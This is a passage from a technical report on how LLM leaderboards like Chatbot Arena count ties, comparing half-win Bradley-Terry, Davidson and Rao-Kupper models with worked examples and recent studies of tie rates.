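The reversal would occur even without the 100 ties between A and B. Half-win counting would then put A 43 points ahead of B instead of 14. Dropping those ties discards the only direct evidence about the pair.

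Counting ties as half-wins describes these battles better. With ties dropped, B's 209-point lead implies an expected score of 77% against A, although the two tied every time they met. With half-wins, A's expected score against B is 52%. If the judge was too careless to notice differences, dropping ties could still correctly identify the model with better answers, but the result would depend on B's 12 decided battles with C. Both leads are uncertain because each is less than twice its standard error.

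Real leaderboards don't have balanced schedules. According to Arena's policy page *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the site may show new and leading models more often, and it reweights the battles so that this doesn't bias the scores. Chiang and colleagues weight each battle by one divided by the probability that the site would choose that pair. If one pair meets ten times as often as another, each of its battles gets a tenth of the weight, so the two pairs have about equal influence.

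With weights like these, the match-point rule also applies to an uneven schedule, as long as every pair meets sometimes. The ratings rank models by their average half-win rate against all the others. A model that often ties with opponents it usually beats in decided battles tends to rank lower than it would if ties were dropped.

### How Arena has counted ties

On 3 May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published Arena's first leaderboard, with Elo ratings computed from about a week of votes. The code was part of FastChat, the open-source software behind the site. In a copy of the code on Hugging Face, the Elo function scores a both-bad vote as a tie and stops with an error if a vote is not one of the available options.

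The same file removes ties before it charts the models' win rates. LMSYS (2023), the research group that ran the site at the time, did the same in a data release that July, which charted win fractions in "non-tied" battles and showed how to compute Elo ratings from the data. The script also accepts an option to exclude ties, but nothing in this copy uses it, so the ratings include ties even when the option is turned on.

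Chiang and colleagues announced the move to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, when the site had more than 130,000 votes. Elo ratings had varied considerably with the order of the battles, so the team had been shuffling the battles 1,000 times and combining the results. This made the ratings stable but the confidence intervals too wide. Elo's main advantage is that it can follow a player whose strength changes, but this mattered little because the models mostly stay the same. The new ratings were very similar on average to the old ones, and the ranking was almost the same.

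The treatment of ties did not change. The announcement says that a tie counts as "half a win and half a loss", and the published code does this in two ways. Both work around a limitation of the standard statistics software that Arena used, which accepts only wins and losses.

The copy on Hugging Face duplicates every battle, so a win becomes two wins and a tie becomes one win for each model. Another version, reprinted in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, builds a table of wins in which each entry is 2W + T, where W is the number of wins and T is the number of ties. The post describes the doubling as a way to make sure that no win is underrepresented. In practice, it makes a tie count as half a win, since 2W + T is twice W + T/2. Doubling every count doesn't change the best-fitting ratings.

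If the extra rows from the doubling were treated as new battles, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 1.4. Arena's code avoided this by resampling the original battles, refitting the ratings each time and measuring how much they varied.

A later version needed no duplicates. Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations* describes a rewrite that cut the time for 100 resampled fits from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. The new code stores each battle's result as 1, 0.5 or 0 and uses a custom fitting routine that accepts all three values. It first sets every result to 0.5 and then overwrites the wins and losses, so both-bad votes still count as ties. A misspelled or unknown vote would also count as a tie, whereas the 2023 Elo function would have rejected it.

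Arena now uses a package called Arena-Rank. LMArena said at its release that the package powers all the site's leaderboards and that nobody had maintained the FastChat code since the project became a company. The new code runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code, reweights battles and calculates confidence intervals with a formula instead of resampling. Arena's policy page still listed Arena-Rank as the ranking pipeline in April 2026.

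Neither the announcement nor the documentation for LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package states what value it gives a tie. The documentation's example loads a public set of Arena votes and passes the winner column to the Bradley-Terry fit unfiltered. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* lists "tie" and "both_bad" as possible outcomes of a vote, so the package must either drop such votes or turn them into numbers.

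A tie almost certainly still counts as half a win. Arena has a separate leaderboard without ties, which would be pointless if the main one already left them out. The announcement mentions only the Bradley-Terry model and an extension that adjusts for features such as the style of an answer, and neither has a parameter for ties. In such a model, 0.5 is the only value that treats both sides of a tie alike. Both-bad votes are less certain to get the same value, because an analyst could reasonably drop them and keep ordinary ties.

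### Half-wins in recent research

Researchers who build their own rankings often use the same rule. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had AI judges compare 20 language models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, and on reworded versions of them. They write that a model with an explicit probability for ties is more natural, but they base their main results on the W + T/2 matrix and use the Davidson model only as a check.

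The judges compared all 190 pairs of models on every version of every question, so the schedule was balanced. The half-win ratings must therefore rank the models in the same order as a count of match points. The Bradley-Terry fit also estimates the gaps between models and gives a prediction for each pair.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well the fitted ratings predicted held-back comparisons. On average, the ratings predicted them slightly better than each pair's own record in the fitting data did, which suggests that one number per model was an adequate summary. The test counted the held-back ties as half-wins too, so its result is not evidence that a tie is worth half a win.

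In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) entered every battle as two rows, much as FastChat did. A decisive battle becomes a win for one model and a loss for the other, and a tie becomes a win for each. They then measured how few votes would have to change to produce a new leader. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, reversing three votes or removing five was enough.

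Reversing a vote moves one match point from one model to the other, and turning a tie into a win moves half a point. Deciding six ties between the same two models in favour of one of them would therefore move as many match points as reversing three votes. A change in the tie convention affects every tie at once, so it could easily change the leader on a leaderboard this close at the top.

But Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose the votes that would have the largest effect. When they changed votes at random, the overall ranking hardly moved. Dropping ties should have a similarly small effect if the ties are spread evenly among the models, and a larger effect if some models tie much more than others.

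Ties in the matrix can also come from measured performance instead of a judgment that two answers are equal. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) ranks recommendation algorithms by their measured performance, with an interval of one standard deviation on either side of each result. If two algorithms' intervals overlap, they tie and each gets 0.5 in W. An ordinary Bradley-Terry program then computes the ratings.

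This works as a tie threshold that depends on how noisy the results are. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.82 and another 0.80. They tie if both standard deviations are 0.015, but the first wins if both are 0.005. More precise measurements would turn some ties into wins and spread the ratings out, even if every algorithm's average performance stayed the same.

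## Rating models that give ties their own probability

Counting a tie as half a win lets the Bradley-Terry model use ties, but the model still can't predict them. Rao and Kupper published an extension that can in 1967, and Davidson published another in 1970. Both keep a single strength for each competitor and add one parameter, ν (nu), which controls how often ties occur.

### A threshold or a third option

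In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie is a failure to perceive a difference. The judge perceives the real difference between the competitors plus some random error, and names a winner only if the result exceeds a threshold. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probabilities are:

- A wins: a/(a + νb)
- B wins: b/(νa + b)
- tie: (ν² − 1)ab/((a + νb)(νa + b))

The smallest possible ν is 1, which sets the threshold to zero and leaves the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

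Suppose A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, a gap of 241 rating points, and ν is 2. A wins 4/(4 + 2) = 66.7% of battles, B wins 1/(8 + 1) = 11.1%, and the other (3 × 4)/(6 × 9) = 22.2% are ties. On the rating scale, this ν is a threshold of 120 points, so A wins as often as it would under Bradley-Terry with a lead of 120 points.

Davidson's model has no threshold. The tie is a third option that competes with A and B for the judge's vote, and its strength is ν times the geometric mean of theirs, √(ab):

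- A wins: a/(a + b + ν√(ab))
- B wins: b/(a + b + ν√(ab))
- tie: ν√(ab)/(a + b + ν√(ab))

The parameter ν can be any number from 0 up, and 0 gives Bradley-Terry. If A has a strength of 4, B has a strength of 1 and ν is 1, a tie has a strength of 2. A then wins 4/7 of the battles (57.1%), B wins 1/7 (14.3%), and 2/7 are ties (28.6%).

The two versions of ν are on different scales. A ν of 2 in the first model and 1 in the second both produce ties in a third of battles between equals, which makes the models easy to compare:

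| Strengths | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 66.7 / 22.2 / 11.1 | 57.1 / 28.6 / 14.3 |
| 100 and 1 | 98.0 / 1.5 / 0.5 | 90.1 / 9.0 / 0.9 |

In both models, ties are most likely between equals and become less likely as the rating gap grows. The probability falls much more slowly in Davidson's model, where a competitor 100 times as strong as its opponent still ties 9% of the time. However, some evidence, covered in the next section, suggests that real tie rates hardly depend on the rating gap.

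### What they imply for half-wins and dropped ties

Davidson's model gives a reason to count a tie as half a win, which Huang and colleagues call a heuristic. A win for A adds log a to the log-likelihood, and a tie between A and B adds ½ log a + ½ log b + log ν. Every battle also subtracts the logarithm of the formula's denominator, whatever the result. The estimated strengths therefore depend on the results only through each competitor's wins plus half its ties and the total number of ties, which helps to set ν.

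The match-point rule therefore holds here, as it does for Bradley-Terry. If every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors in the same order as half-win counting, but the gaps between their ratings differ. In the earlier example, where A, B and C played 100 battles per pair, A's and B's ratings relative to C are +56 and +42 with half-wins, and +154 and +116 with Davidson's model.

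Dropping ties can also be justified in this model. A's probability of winning a decided battle is a/(a + b), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a Bradley-Terry fit to the decided battles estimates the same strengths from less data. The loss of precision is usually small. If the other pairs have already determined ν, dropping a tie between two equal competitors loses no information about which is better. With strengths of 4 and 1, dropping ties loses about 14% of the information about the gap.

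Yet in the three-way example, dropping ties puts B ahead of A, while Davidson's model puts A first. The two methods can disagree this much because the model doesn't fit the example. With a single ν, the model predicts ties in 62% to 64% of each pair's battles, but the actual shares were 0%, 88% and 100%.

In the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. The odds of a win against a loss are:

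(a/b) × (νa + b)/(a + νb)

The second factor is above 1 whenever A is stronger and ties are possible. With strengths of 4 and 1, A wins six decided battles for each one it loses, instead of four, so the apparent rating gap is 311 points rather than 241. The gap grows because the threshold turns close battles into ties, and the stronger competitor wins a larger share of the remaining battles.

Counting ties as half-wins comes closer to the true gap in this example. It gives A an expected score of 77.8%, which corresponds to a gap of 218 points. For a single pair, the Rao-Kupper model gets the true gap from two rates given earlier in this report. A's wins-only rate gives odds of 2 to 1, and its win-or-tie rate gives odds of 8 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 4 to 1, which is the true ratio of strengths.

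For competitors that are close in strength and tie a share t of their battles, the distortions are simple:

| If ties follow | Half-wins multiply the gap by | Dropping ties multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1 − t | 1 |
| Rao-Kupper | 1 − t² | 1 + t |

At a tie rate of 20%, counting each tie as half a win shrinks the rating gap by 20% if Davidson's model is right, but by only 4% if the Rao-Kupper model is right. Dropping ties leaves the gap unchanged under Davidson's model and widens it by 20% under Rao-Kupper.

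The match-point rule doesn't carry over to Rao-Kupper, because the value of a tie depends on the opponent. If results are valued by how far they move the fitted rating, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1, a tie is worth (1 − w)/(1 + t), where w and t are the competitor's predicted shares of wins and ties. For A, with strength 4 to B's 1, a tie is worth 0.27, while for B it is worth 0.73. Between equals it is worth exactly 0.5, so ranking with ties counted as half-wins remains a good approximation among close competitors.

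The two models also imply different choices by judges who have no tie button. Under Rao-Kupper, a judge with no threshold would prefer A in 80% of battles, so the ties would split 60 to 40 in A's favour. Davidson's formula is derived from the axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on whether a third is available. If that held when the tie button was removed, the ties would split 80 to 20, like the decided battles.

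OpenAI's GDPval results may offer a small test, if the earlier guess is right that the "no ties" figures come from graders who also had to pick a winner for each tie. Under that guess, the wins, ties and losses allow a prediction from each model:

| AI model | Published "no ties" | Rao-Kupper | Davidson | Half-win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 37.1% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 61.0% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 60.4% |
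| GPT-5.2 Pro | 67.6% | 67.4% | 69.8% | 67.1% |

Rao-Kupper comes within 0.2 points each time. Half-wins are nearly as close, and three figures whose meaning is uncertain aren't enough to choose between the two. But if the guess about their meaning is right, these ties split much more evenly than Davidson's axiom implies.

### Fitting Arena's votes

The largest test of both models on chatbot data is *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Ameli, Zhuang, Stoica and Mahoney, which used 1,374,996 Arena comparisons of 129 AI models as of September 2024. Ties made up 20.4% of these comparisons. The paper's slides give the share of ties in Arena's data as over a third, which might include both-bad votes.

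The researchers fitted 30 configurations of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. With a single tie parameter, ν, errors on ties exceeded 10%. That parameter sets the same tie rate for all evenly matched pairs, so it can't describe a pair that ties unusually often for its rating gap. Rao-Kupper fitted slightly better than Davidson with the same number of parameters, which is weak evidence for a threshold.

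The obvious remedy is a separate tie parameter for each pair. But 3,455 pairs had met, so this would require 3,455 parameters, many of them estimated from few battles. The factored tie model builds them from a smaller set. Each AI model i gets k fitted numbers, g_i, and k fixed constants, φ_i, and the parameter for a pair is:

η_ij = g_i·φ_j + g_j·φ_i, with ν_ij = e^η_ij

The dot means multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. Suppose k is 1, A has a fitted number of 0.3 and a constant of 1, and B has 0.4 and 0.5. Then η is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 and ν is 1.73. In the Rao-Kupper version, A and B would tie 27% of the time if they were equally strong. The researchers add the two contributions because, with multiplication, a low value for one AI model would suppress its ties with every opponent.

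The constants come from a cosine formula that depends on each AI model's position in the list. This makes the results reproducible, but reordering the list changes which patterns of ties the factored model can represent.

With 129 AI models, each factor adds 129 parameters. A single-ν model has 130 parameters, and a model with 20 factors has 2,709. The largest configuration has 3,225 because it also includes covariance terms, which let the amount of randomness differ between pairs. This configuration took about 140 times as long to fit as the single-ν Rao-Kupper model.

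Ameli and colleagues report that the factored model cut errors on ties by two orders of magnitude. The appendix shows improvements of one to two orders of magnitude, but these are in each AI model's overall rates, averaged over all its opponents. A fit with many tie parameters per AI model can match those averages directly. Errors for individual pairs fell less, by a factor of about six.

To test prediction, the researchers fitted each configuration to 90% of the data and compared it with the other 10%. These are the results without covariance terms:

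| Model | Parameters | Tie error, all data | Tie error, held-out data | Divergence, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, single ν | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 | 3.16 |
| Rao-Kupper, 1 factor | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 3.31 |
| Rao-Kupper, 10 factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 3.17 |
| Rao-Kupper, 20 factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 4.14 |
| Davidson, single ν | 130 | 109.8 | 70.0 | 3.28 |
| Davidson, 1 factor | 258 | 90.1 | 42.7 | 2.76 |
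| Davidson, 10 factors | 1,419 | 25.7 | 31.4 | 2.95 |
| Davidson, 20 factors | 2,709 | 17.2 | 73.4 | 3.42 |

Lower is better in every column, and the numbers are comparable only within a column. The tie error gives most weight to pairs that met often. The divergence measures the distance between the predicted and actual shares of wins, ties and losses, and gives every pair equal weight.

Twenty factors fit the full data best but predict held-out ties about as badly as a single ν, because the extra parameters overfit to noise in the sample. Ten factors roughly halve the held-out tie error. But in the Rao-Kupper version they leave the divergence unchanged, so they seem to help only for pairs with many battles.

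Davidson's model with one factor seems to offer the best trade-off between predictive accuracy and number of parameters. It has the lowest held-out divergence of any configuration with ties and only 128 more parameters than the single-ν version. Adding one factor makes Rao-Kupper's predictions worse. This can happen because the constants vary from one AI model to another, so a single factor can't reproduce the same ν for every pair.

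The Bayesian information criterion, a standard check on whether extra parameters are justified, leads to a similar conclusion. For a dataset this size, it penalizes each parameter by about 7 units of log-likelihood. Davidson's single factor adds a penalty of about 900 units and improves the log-likelihood by about 3,200. The largest Rao-Kupper configuration has a penalty about 22,000 units larger than the single-ν version's and improves the log-likelihood by about 7,000.

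### How far the rankings moved

The top AI models' ranks were stable across the configurations, while lower-ranked AI models moved more. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Across all 30 configurations, τ ranged from 0.96 to 1. At 0.96, two rankings of the 129 AI models differ in the order of about 165 of the 8,256 pairs, or 2%.

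Covariance terms changed the rankings more than tie parameters did. They work by dividing the rating difference between two AI models by a measure of how variable that difference is. Two closely related AI models might do well and badly on the same prompts, so even a small difference in strength could show up consistently. When the researchers grouped the rankings by similarity, the first split was between configurations with and without covariance terms, and the next was between simple and complex versions of those terms. The number of tie factors had less effect on the grouping.

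The study also compares the two simple conventions, since its 30 configurations include Bradley-Terry with ties counted as half-wins and with ties dropped. Both are in the group without covariance terms. Davidson's single-ν ranking falls between them in the clustering order, as its mathematical links to both would suggest.

The result is reassuring, but it describes one leaderboard in September 2024.

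Benchmarks with right and wrong answers can compare every pair of AI models equally often. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) used four benchmarks of 30 olympiad-style maths problems each and had 20 AI models attempt every problem 80 times. An AI model beats another on an attempt if it alone is right, and they tie if both are right or both are wrong. Each benchmark therefore gives 2,400 comparisons for every pair.

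In this design, each correct answer adds half a match point against every opponent, so match points rank the AI models by accuracy. Half-win Bradley-Terry and Davidson must also rank them by accuracy. Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods, including Bradley-Terry, Davidson and Rao-Kupper, and used average accuracy as the standard. Depending on the benchmark, between 19 and 34 of the other methods ranked the models in the same order as average accuracy did. The largest disagreements came from a few voting rules and methods that weight problems by difficulty.

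### Is the better fit worth the complexity?

The factored model is hard to justify if the goal is only a ranking. It adds many parameters, barely changes the top of the leaderboard and can predict worse with too many factors. Even the largest Rao-Kupper configuration raises the typical probability assigned to a vote's actual outcome only from 36.4% to 36.6%.

A single ν is much easier to justify. It adds only one parameter and, if ties follow the chosen model, removes the compression that makes ratings that count ties as half-wins hard to compare between leaderboards.

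Extra tie parameters help when the tie rate matters, for example to a company considering a cheaper AI model. A single ν predicts that rate poorly for pairs that tie unusually often or rarely. But if the company has hundreds of direct comparisons between the two AI models, it can count the ties instead.

Rating models that give each competitor a single score cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, however many tie parameters they have. Huang and colleagues point out that fitting such results with a single set of scores can distort the ranking. They also treat it as a contradiction when A ties B and B ties C, but A and C do not tie. This pattern is consistent with the Rao-Kupper model. If A leads B by 80 points and B leads C by 80, both gaps are below a threshold of 120, but A's 160-point lead over C is above it.

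### Leaderboards that use Davidson's model

*ORAV* (2026) uses Davidson's model with a single ν to rank five systems that generate video with sound. In its 380 tasks, the systems receive reference images, clips and recordings and must use specific elements of each. An AI judge compares two results at a time in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. The published win rates treat ties differently from the ratings, counting each tie as half a win.

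Davidson's model suits ties of this kind particularly well. Suppose each verdict independently follows the Bradley-Terry model, with strengths a and b. A wins both with probability a²/(a + b)², B wins both with probability b²/(a + b)², and the verdicts conflict with probability 2ab/(a + b)². These are Davidson's formulas with strengths a² and b² and ν = 2. If position bias multiplies the odds of the answer shown first by the same factor c in every pair, Davidson's formulas still hold, with ν = c + 1/c.

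But squaring the strengths doubles the rating gap. If A wins 80% of single verdicts, it wins both verdicts 64% of the time, loses both 4% of the time and ties the other 32%. Its odds in decided comparisons are then 16 to 1, up from 4 to 1 for single verdicts, while counting each tie as half a win gives the original 80%. Davidson ratings built from paired verdicts therefore aren't comparable with ratings built from single votes. This calculation assumes the two verdicts are independent, which is unlikely because the same judge reads the same two answers twice.

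*Before the Action* also judges each pair in both orders and uses Davidson's model for its leaderboard, *HypoArena*. The leaderboard ranks 15 AI models and a reference answer taken from expert documents. The reference is fourth, with 1590.5 points and a win rate of 57.8%. GLM-5.1 ranks below it with 1581.9 points, despite a higher win rate of 59.1%.

Ties may explain the reversal. The 16 published win rates average 42%, but they would average 50% if the schedule were balanced and ties counted as half-wins. The win rates therefore seem to count a tie as a win for neither side, which lowers the win rate of a competitor that ties often. The ratings are also averages over six subject areas, which alone could change the order.

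Most leaderboards have not adopted these models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government arena that published its first ranking in November 2025 and updates it weekly with Bradley-Terry models. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also uses Bradley-Terry and counts ties as half-wins.

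## Does a tie show that two models are equally strong?

Counting a tie as half a win for each model pulls their ratings together, on the premise that a tie shows they are equally strong. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue that a tie more often means the prompt was easy or purely factual and both models succeeded.

Suppose a visitor asks a strong model and a weak one for the capital of France. Both answer "Paris", and the visitor votes for a tie. If the strong model leads by 400 points, its expected score under Elo is 0.91, so with K at 4 it loses 1.64 points for the tie. It would have gained only 0.36 for a win, so it needs four or five wins to make up for one tie. Yet almost any model would have answered correctly, so the tie is hardly evidence that the two are equally strong.

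In the simplest version of this account, a fixed share e of prompts is too easy to separate any two models. Every battle on these prompts is a tie, and all other battles follow the Bradley-Terry model. A tie then has probability e whatever the ratings are, so each tie adds the constant log e to the log-likelihood. Leaving ties out therefore doesn't change the best-fitting ratings.

Real prompts vary more than that, so the same two models can tie often or rarely depending on what people ask. Suppose a voter calls a tie whenever both models succeed or both fail. On an easy prompt that the strong model gets right 99% of the time and the weak one 95%, they tie 94% of the time. On a harder prompt, with success rates of 80% and 30%, they tie 38% of the time. On a very hard prompt, with rates of 10% and 1%, ties rise again to 89%, although Arena's voters could mark most of these "both are bad".

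### Predicting battles without tie updates

Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings predict votes better if the rating system skips its update after each tie. They used three public sets of Arena battles, in each of which 30% to 40% of the battles were ties:

- LMArena, with 106,000 battles between 55 text models
- SearchArena, with 24,000 battles between 13 models that search for information
- VisionArena, with 30,000 battles between 17 models that can read images

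They ran four rating systems on each set. Two were Elo and a version of Bradley-Terry that adjusts its ratings slightly after every vote instead of fitting all the votes at once. The others were Glicko-2, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and TrueSkill, which was built to match players on Xbox Live.

The researchers took the battles in chronological order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie if the two models' expected scores differed by no more than a chosen margin, and a win for the higher-rated model otherwise. With a margin of 0.2, for example, they would predict a tie for any two models less than about 70 points apart. They chose the margin on the first 5% of battles, while updating ratings after ties so that the choice would not favour their hypothesis, and measured accuracy on the other 95%. They kept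 ties in the test even when they did not use ties to update the ratings.

These are the percentages of all battles, ties included, that each system predicted correctly:

| Rating system | SearchArena, with tie updates | SearchArena, without | VisionArena, with tie updates | VisionArena, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9 | 45.0 | 42.8 | 45.1 |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 47.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.3 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 47.5 |
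| TrueSkill | 46.9 | 46.9 | 47.2 | 47.5 |

Averaged over the three sets, the relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. As a control, the researchers skipped the same number of updates, chosen at random from both ties and decided battles. That changed average accuracy by at most 0.1%, so the gain did not come simply from making fewer updates.

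The gains are fairly consistent but small. For Bradley-Terry on VisionArena, a gain of half a percentage point means about 140 more correct predictions in 28,500 battles. Skipping tie updates gave better predictions at every margin the researchers tried. They needed to test several because a larger margin produces more predicted ties, so the choice of margin could have affected the result.

They also measured accuracy on decided battles alone, where the prediction depends only on which model has the higher rating. For Bradley-Terry, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.1% on SearchArena and from 69.5% to 69.9% on VisionArena. For TrueSkill on VisionArena, it fell from 70.0% to 69.7%.

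These gains may also have a cause unrelated to what a tie means. In a system that updates after every vote by a fixed step, K, the ratings never settle, because each win or loss moves them away from their long-run values. If two closely matched models tie 35% of their battles, skipping the ties removes the compression and widens the long-run gap between their ratings by a factor of 1/0.65, or 1.54. The random fluctuations around that gap also grow, but only by the square root of that factor, 1.24. The stronger model therefore has the higher rating more of the time, and the system predicts the winner more often. Keeping the ties and cutting K by 35% would have the same effect.

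This explanation fits the pattern of results. Elo and the step-by-step Bradley-Terry system gained the most, while Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which make smaller updates as a rating becomes more certain, gained less. Skipping updates at random changes neither the long-run gap nor the fluctuations, and it had almost no effect on accuracy. Tang and colleagues describe how they tuned the margin but don't describe tuning K, so their results can't rule out this explanation. Arena's own leaderboard fits all the votes at once and has no such fluctuations, so dropping ties might not improve it in the same way.

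### The prompts that end in ties

A second experiment by Tang and colleagues tests their account of ties more directly. They had GPT-4.1 grade the prompts of 3,000 LMArena battles from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. They calculated a risk ratio for each grade, which is above 1 if ties are more likely than usual. The ratio was 1.37 for the easiest prompts and 1.35 for the most objective ones. The most subjective prompts had fewer ties than usual, and the ratios for the other grades were not clearly different from 1.

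If 35% of all battles are ties, a risk ratio of 1.37 means a tie rate of about 48% on the easiest prompts. Voters still picked a winner on more than half of them, perhaps because one answer was friendlier or better laid out. The experiment is decent evidence that easy prompts tie more often, but such prompts can't account for most ties unless they are very common. If a tenth of all prompts had a difficulty grade of 0, they would produce only about 13% of the ties.

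The grades are also a weak point, because they come from a single AI model and the paper reports no check of them against human grades. Difficulty and subjectivity also overlap, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of a question being easy from the effect of it having one right answer. The question about the capital of France, for example, would presumably get 0 for both difficulty and subjectivity.

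The ties in these sets probably include both-bad votes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.8 million Arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024. Ordinary ties made up 18.7% of the votes and both-bad votes made up 17.0%. Only their sum, 35.7%, falls within the 30% to 40% range that Tang and colleagues give. If voters cast many of their both-bad votes on hard prompts, counting both kinds of vote as ties would hide part of the link between easy prompts and ordinary ties, and the true risk ratio for ordinary ties could be higher than 1.37.

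### Close ratings and similar answers

If ties indicate equal strength, they should be more common between models with similar ratings. Tang and colleagues sorted all 106,000 LMArena battles by rating gap and found almost no relation between the gap and ties. The risk ratio for a tie stayed close to 1 for 90% of the battles and fell only to between 0.89 and 0.96 in the 10% with the largest gaps.

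But this is less damaging to the usual view than it seems, because the rating models in which close strengths produce ties also predict little change over small gaps. If equally strong models tie 35% of the time, the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models predict these tie rates:

| Rating gap | Davidson | Rao-Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% |
| 200 | 32% | 26% |
| 400 | 24% | 13% |

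Most LMArena battles were probably between models with fairly similar ratings. The higher-rated model won only about 61% of the decided battles, which is what a gap of about 80 points would produce. The small drop in the tie rate in the top tenth is also roughly what Davidson's model predicts for gaps of 120 to 210 points. A flat tie rate over such a narrow range can't be used to decide between the two accounts.

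In another analysis of Arena votes, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties were more common between closely matched models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decided battles, the tie rate had a correlation of −0.575 with the stronger model's margin of victory. The median tie rate was 11.4% for all these pairs, but 21.1% for those in which the stronger model won no more than 60% of the decided battles.

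The pairs in Lee's data were much further apart. In the median pair, the stronger model won about 82% of decided battles, equivalent to a 265-point lead if ties are dropped. If near-equal models tie 21% of the time, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate of about 17% at that margin, and Rao-Kupper predicts about 15%. Lee's median tie rate was 11.4%, lower than both predictions, so ties may depend on closeness even more than these models assume. Lee's tie rates are so low that they probably leave out both-bad votes. Including those votes would blur the relation between ties and closeness, because two weak models can earn a both-bad vote without being close in strength.

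So both the prompt and the gap probably affect the tie rate. The similarity of the answers matters too. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) grouped the model pairs in Arena's 1.8 million votes by how closely the two models were related. Versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, different sizes of one model generation in 43%, and unrelated models in 35%. These figures apparently include both-bad votes.

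Related models tend to have similar ratings, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why they tie more often. When Bakshi and colleagues grouped pairs by rating gap, different sizes of a model tied more often than unrelated models in every group, and different versions did so in three of the four groups. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also tied more often, with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.43. Two versions of a model may give nearly the same answer, even to a hard question.

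Related models can tie often even when one is better. When voters chose between related models, they favoured the stronger one more heavily than the ratings implied. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decided battles with the smaller Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues express this effect as a multiplier on the rating gap. For versions of the same model, it was 1.37 with ties dropped and 1.19 with ties counted as half-wins. A developer checking whether a new version is better than the old one should look at the direct votes between them and consider ties separately from decided votes.

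Bakshi and colleagues also tested a rating model that allows related models to tie more often and to have more lopsided votes when they don't tie. It cut the average error in predicting votes by only about 0.1%, and nearly all of that gain came from the part that models ties. The ranking barely changed, and none of the ranked models moved more than three places. This supports the view that the rating gap alone is a poor guide to which battles will tie, but the rating model improves predictions by using ties rather than ignoring them.

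### Should a leaderboard ignore ties?

Even if most ties did come from easy prompts, it might still make sense for a leaderboard to count them. Ratings that leave out ties describe only the prompts that can separate two models, while ratings that count a tie as half a win describe the average prompt. Someone who mostly asks easy questions would gain little from switching to the stronger model, and ties are evidence of that.

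More accurate predictions also don't guarantee a fairer ranking. Visitors write their prompts before they know which models will answer, so strong and weak models should get easy prompts about equally often. Ties on those prompts then bring the ratings closer together without favouring any model. The ranking could still be biased between models that were on the site at different times, if prompts became harder or easier in between.

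In practice, counting ties as half-wins gives nearly the same ratings as dropping them. Chen and colleagues calculated ratings for 129 Arena models both ways, treating both-bad votes as ties, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.999. Because the ratings cover a wide range, the correlation could be this high even if some models with similar ratings swapped places. But it makes it unlikely that counting ties as half-wins seriously distorts the overall order.

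A better solution might be to keep the ties but give less weight to prompts that can't separate models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, do something similar for voters. They count a tie as 0.5 and give each voter k a number, θ_k, for how well that person tells strong models from weak ones. The probability that model i beats model j in that voter's eyes is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_k(R_i − R_j)))

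A vote with result W (1, 0.5 or 0) pushes model i's rating up or down in proportion to θ_k(W − P). Someone who voted for a tie in every battle would get a θ of 0, so their votes would have no effect on the ratings.

Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea from the statistics of school tests, where each question, rather than each marker, has the equivalent number. A leaderboard could likewise give each prompt its own θ. If the question about France had a tenth of the usual θ, the strong model's expected score on it would be 0.56 instead of 0.91, and the tie would lower its rating by about 0.02 points instead of 1.64. A tie on a prompt that usually separates models would still have its full effect.

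θ is hard to estimate for each prompt because, as Lee found, more than 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair of models appeared only once. A leaderboard would therefore have to predict from a prompt's text how well the prompt separates models, perhaps with an AI grader like the one Tang and colleagues used. Any errors by the grader would affect the ratings.

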